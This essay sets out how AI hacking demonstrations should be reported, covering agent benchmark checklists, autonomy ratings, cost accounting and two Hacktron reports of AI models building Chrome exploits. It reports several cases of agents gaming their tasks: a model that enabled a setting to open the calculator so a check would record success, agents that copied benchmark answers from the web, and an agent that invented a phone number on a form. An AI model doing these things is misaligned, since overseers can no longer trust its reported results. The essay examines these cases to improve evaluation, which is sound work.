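Several groups have tried to set standards for testing agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether an agent needs the intended ability to complete a task, whether a passing score means that the agent completed it, and how openly the benchmark's makers report their results. For reporting, the checklist calls for public data and software, a clear statement of the ability measured, an estimate of the effect of known flaws, a measure of statistical significance and a baseline for comparison.

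Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench. They found problems with the tasks in seven, problems with the scoring in seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten. Testing a do-nothing agent as a baseline would have immediately revealed a problem with one customer-service benchmark. Some of its airline tasks were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and beat an agent running GPT-4o.

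The checklist also improved CVE-Bench, the test in which agents exploit known flaws. For one type of attack, the scoring software looked for a certain command in a database log and counted a success even if the command had never run. This error inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points. However, the checklist's reporting items don't include cost or human help, presumably because agents normally take benchmarks unattended.

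*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy and price together for nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% for about a fifth of the price. The team also used a model to help search the logs of four benchmarks. They found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and that a data leak had invalidated one agent's results, which they discarded. The leaderboard's first version didn't cover cybersecurity.

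The advice on open-world evaluations is the closest to what a hacking demonstration needs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers specify what they are measuring, document interventions, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent in real time, do practice runs and report the cost. They followed this advice when testing whether an agent could build a simple phone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which it did. The API bill was about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. Setting up the test took another $50 in API costs and about eight hours of human work. If that work is priced at $100 an hour, the total is about $1,850, or 74 times the $25 that a careless report might give as the cost.

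People intervened five times in that test. The researchers blamed four of the interventions on Apple's rules or a software crash, and one on the agent, which had lost track of its login details. They acknowledged that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgement call. Because they described each intervention, a reader who disagrees can count it differently. Their logs also recorded that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which nobody would have learned from Apple's approval of the app.

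*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rating system for published claims about AI that finds, confirms or repairs vulnerabilities. Evidence is graded E1 if the organisation that built the AI reports the result, E2 if it also gives details others can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 if an independent party has confirmed the result. Autonomy runs from A0 to A5. At A3, the agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without human intervention. A person who only checks the result afterwards doesn't lower the level.

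Lbath and colleagues rate each task separately, so they can rate an agent that exploits flaws but never repairs them. Such an agent has no obvious place on Mayoral-Vilches's scale. Applying the levels still takes careful rules. An AI system scored the entries first, and when two of the researchers scored 16 of them, they agreed with the system on the autonomy level of only ten. After they wrote down their scoring preferences and the system rescored everything, they agreed with it on 15.

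None of these four efforts covers everything a hacking demonstration needs. In particular, none fully addresses the author's commercial interests or information the author withholds for safety.

### Eleven items for a fair report

Combining the checklists with the problems described in earlier sections gives this list:

| Item | What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | What the agent did, and whether the claim concerns ability, independence, price, originality or reach | They may otherwise infer all five from one success |
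| Model, harness and date | The exact version, settings and software, and when the runs took place | Abilities and prices change quickly |
| Runs and failures | How many runs there were, what counted as one, the budget cap and how each run ended | One success gives no idea of reliability |
| Cost | The campaign cost and the full cost | The winning run may be a tiny part of the bill |
| Human hours by role | Who chose the target, built the harness, steered, supplied ideas, stopped runs and checked results, and for how long | An hour of restarting a program and an hour of expert advice have different effects on a claim of autonomy |
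| Supplied information | Everything the agent received at the start | A description of the flaw can turn failure into success |
| Source of the solution | Whether the agent had internet access, and what a search of the logs found | The agent may have copied the answer |
| Target conditions | The software version, the defences and any monitoring | An exploit may work only on an old or unprotected system |
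| Independent checking | Who confirmed the result and what they could examine | Authors can misjudge their own results |
| Interests | What the author sells, who paid, and any ties to the model's developer | Readers can look harder at claims that benefit the author |
| Withheld information | What is missing, why, and when it will appear | They can tell a safety precaution from an oversight |

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. It couldn't identify the exact model in 73.6% of them, and could only partly identify it in another 12.5%. None of the papers discussed the problem. In one of the study's own experiments, attacks meant to make a model reveal a secret succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on another. *Holistic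 Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, so readers also need the date of the test.

Testers also have to define a run before they can count failures. If an agent tries ten approaches in one long session and only the last works, they could count nine failed runs and one success, or a single successful run. Either definition is acceptable if testers state it and include all the spending.

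A report should make clear what its author doesn't know. If it leaves out the hours people spent helping, readers can't tell whether nobody helped or nobody kept a record. Even a rough estimate, such as "between five and ten hours", lets readers calculate a range of costs.

All this needn't take much space. The invented firm that advertised a $12 break-in could have written:

> Our agent exploited a flaw in an invoicing program in one of 40 runs. The API cost was $480, and the full cost, including 19 hours of labour at $100 an hour, was about $2,430. An engineer with ten years' experience worked for six of those hours and told the agent which of 3,000 files to read. A student had described the flaw online a year earlier. The agent could search the web, and we have not checked whether it read that description. We attacked a copy on our own machine, with the login page disabled and nobody monitoring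 for intruders. We sell security software, and no outsider has repeated the test.

This version would cover nearly the whole list if it also included the names of the model and harness and the date of the runs. A marketing department might resist it because it is less exciting than the original announcement.

### Disclosure and misuse

A security firm might object that a fuller report would help criminals. This is a good reason to withhold some information. A working exploit, the location of an unpatched flaw or a list of failed approaches could save an attacker a lot of work.

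Most of the eleven items carry little risk of this kind. The invented firm's statement gives costs, hours, failures and test conditions, but a criminal couldn't use it to find the flaw or repeat the attack. The author can disclose that an engineer chose the file and that 39 runs failed, but leave out the file's name and what the agent tried in those runs.

A criminal would find $2,430 and a need for expert help less attractive than the $12 price the firm had already advertised, though any published price could encourage someone to try. When the full cost is very low, defenders also need to know it so they can decide which systems to patch first.

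Logs are the hardest part of a report to publish, because outsiders need them to check for copied answers and unreported help, but the log of a successful attack shows how to carry it out. A firm could let an independent evaluator read the logs in confidence, then publish the evaluator's counts of prompts, failures and web searches. It could also publish a hash of the logs immediately and release the logs once most users have installed the patch.

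### Two Chrome exploits

Two reports from Hacktron, a company that sells AI code review, show how much difference these items make. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (April 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 built an exploit for the old version of the Chrome browser inside Discord, a chat app. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, published in July by the company's chief technology officer, Pedhapati, describes a similar test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Both exploits opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an attacker could run other programs.

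| Item | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The model wrote a working exploit with a person's guidance | The model wrote one with "limited nudges" |
| Model, harness and date | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, over a week | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with 74 sub-agents, over three days; harness not named |
| Runs and failures | 22 sessions and 27 failed approaches before one success | One success; runs with two other models abandoned |
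| Cost | $2,283 for the API and $4,000 for labour | $1,596.89 for the API; nothing for labour or the abandoned runs |
| Human hours by role | About 20 hours of guidance, not divided by role | Not given |
| Supplied information | Known flaws and the records of their repair | Chrome's engine code and the records of its security repairs |
| Source of the solution | One of the two flaws had a public report describing how to use it; internet access not stated | Flaws already repaired; internet access not stated |
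| Target conditions | Chrome 138, nine major versions out of date, without its process sandbox | Chrome 149, a recent version; process sandbox not mentioned |
| Independent checking | None reported | None reported |
| Interests | Hacktron sells security services | The same, and OpenAI is partnering with Hacktron to find flaws in its own systems |
| Withheld information | Little; the exploit is described in detail | Little; the complete exploit code is public |

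The April report is unusually transparent. Its opening summary includes the API bill, the hours of guidance and the age of the target. Running without the process sandbox was also fair, because Discord's main window doesn't use one. Hacktron also disclosed that a real attack on Discord would have needed another flaw to deliver the exploit.

The account of human help is less consistent. Pedhapati, who also ran the April test, described his job as "purely operational", which meant noticing when the model was repeating itself without making progress, ending hopeless sessions and suggesting better targets. Later in the report, he wrote that he had to give "very specific direction" when the model got stuck, and sometimes had to learn part of the problem himself first. After many failures, he also stopped letting the model choose the flaws and picked both of those used in the final exploit himself.

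Choosing the flaws and giving specific direction both contribute to the solution. The 20 hours may have been mostly restarting sessions or mostly expert advice, and a breakdown by role would have shown which. On the scale used by Lbath and colleagues, the April run is no higher than A3, because a person helped whenever the agent got stuck. The "limited nudges" in the July run would probably put it at A3 too. But A3 covers both one reminder and 20 hours of supervision, so readers need the hours as well as the level.

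The April report also describes how the model tried to change the task. When it couldn't finish the exploit, it turned on a setting that let it open the calculator by ordinary means. A program that checked only whether the calculator had opened would have recorded a success. Pedhapati noticed the shortcut, so the final result doesn't depend on it.

With the July report, by contrast, anyone can download the complete exploit, but nobody outside Hacktron can tell how many hours of help it took. Safety can't be the reason for leaving out the hours, since that number is far less useful to an attacker than working code.

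OpenAI's partnership with Hacktron is a reason to look more carefully at a favourable account of an OpenAI model, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong. A banner above the report announces the partnership. The report doesn't state whether the partnership began before the test or whether OpenAI paid for any of the tokens.

### The abandoned runs

Pedhapati gave the same July task to Grok 4.5 and to GPT-5.6 Sol Medium, a version of the OpenAI model with a lower reasoning setting. He stopped both because they were making no progress. He published their token counts, 458 million and 430 million, but not the cost of the runs.

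Sol Ultra used 2.1 billion tokens, averaging about $0.76 per million. If the abandoned runs cost the same per token, they would have added about $675, bringing the July campaign's total to roughly $2,270. That is nearly the same as the April API bill of $2,283, which already included the failed approaches. The estimate is rough because the models have different prices and produced different amounts of text.

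The price of an exploit from Sol Ultra alone excludes the $675, but anyone who didn't know in advance which model would succeed would have had to pay that as well.

The abandoned runs are also weak evidence that the other two models couldn't do the task, because each had used only about a fifth of the tokens that Sol Ultra needed. Pedhapati is an experienced researcher who saw the models repeat failed approaches, so he may well have been right to stop. To compare the models fairly, a reader would need to know how far Sol Ultra had got after 450 million tokens.

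### How far the cost fell

In April, labour made up 64% of the total cost of $6,283. Hacktron valued the 20 hours at $4,000, or $200 an hour. At $100 an hour, labour would have been $2,000, or 47% of a $4,283 total. Both totals may be too low, because it isn't clear that the 20 hours include preparing the harness. Pedhapati called that preparation and managing the sessions one of the hardest parts of the experiment, but described the 20 hours as time spent getting the model out of dead ends.

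The API bill fell by 30% between April and July. Sol Ultra used about 10% fewer tokens than the April test, and its average price per token was about 22% lower, so most of the saving came from cheaper tokens.

The fall in the full cost could be much larger or much smaller than 30%, depending on how many hours of help the July run needed:

| Human hours in July | July total at $100 an hour | Fall since April | July total at $200 an hour | Fall since April |
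|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,697 | 60% | $1,797 | 71% |
| 5 | $2,097 | 51% | $2,597 | 59% |
| 10 | $2,597 | 39% | $3,597 | 43% |
| 20 | $3,597 | 16% | $5,597 | 11% |

Each comparison uses the same wage for both months and leaves out the abandoned runs. The wage affects the result much less than the hours do. Doubling the wage changes the fall by at most 11 percentage points, while raising the hours from one to 20 reduces the fall from 71% to 11% at the higher wage.

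"Limited nudges" suggests that the true figure is nearer the top of the table. If so, the biggest saving was in human time, but the report omits the number that would prove this, its most important point. Pedhapati offers other evidence that the model needed less help. He wrote that it usually abandoned bad ideas when it should, checked its assumptions and kept track of its work over three days, all of which Opus 4.6 had done badly. But these are one person's impressions of one successful run, and a record of the prompts would have been better evidence.

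The two tasks also differed, so we can't credit the whole change to the model. The July target was a much newer version of Chrome, and the exploit combined three flaws instead of two, which may have made the task harder. But Pedhapati divided the July task into three stages with measurable goals, which gave the model more feedback, and he had learned from the first experiment what tends to go wrong. To isolate the effect of the model, Hacktron would need to run Opus 4.6 and Sol Ultra several times each on the same version of Chrome, with the same harness, instructions and rules for human help.

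### The press and the April report

Press coverage soon simplified the April figures. The headline of Paganini (2026), *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, gives only the API bill, which is 36% of Hacktron's own total. It also uses the plural "exploits", although the $2,283 paid for only one.

The article itself is much more accurate. It includes the $6,283 total, quotes the passage about the 20 hours and explains that the model needed heavy guidance, but it leaves out the 27 failed approaches. It also states near the top that the experiment shows models can "find and weaponize vulnerabilities", although Hacktron's model started from flaws that other people had already found.

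Paganini also repeated a weak claim from the original. Hacktron called the exploit "already profitable on the legitimate market" and gave two examples of what companies pay. Google offers $10,000 for an exploit of Chrome's engine, but only for the latest version, and Hacktron's target was nine versions old. Discord had paid $5,000 for an earlier submission. The same payment for this exploit would have left Hacktron with a loss of $1,283, and Hacktron would still have needed the extra flaw to attack Discord.

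Hacktron isn't to blame for another publication's headline, but it could have made a better one more likely. Its opening summary priced the tokens but gave the labour in hours. The combined figure of $6,283 came near the end, after a long technical account of the exploit. The full cost should come first, because a journalist in a hurry will usually take the first dollar figure.
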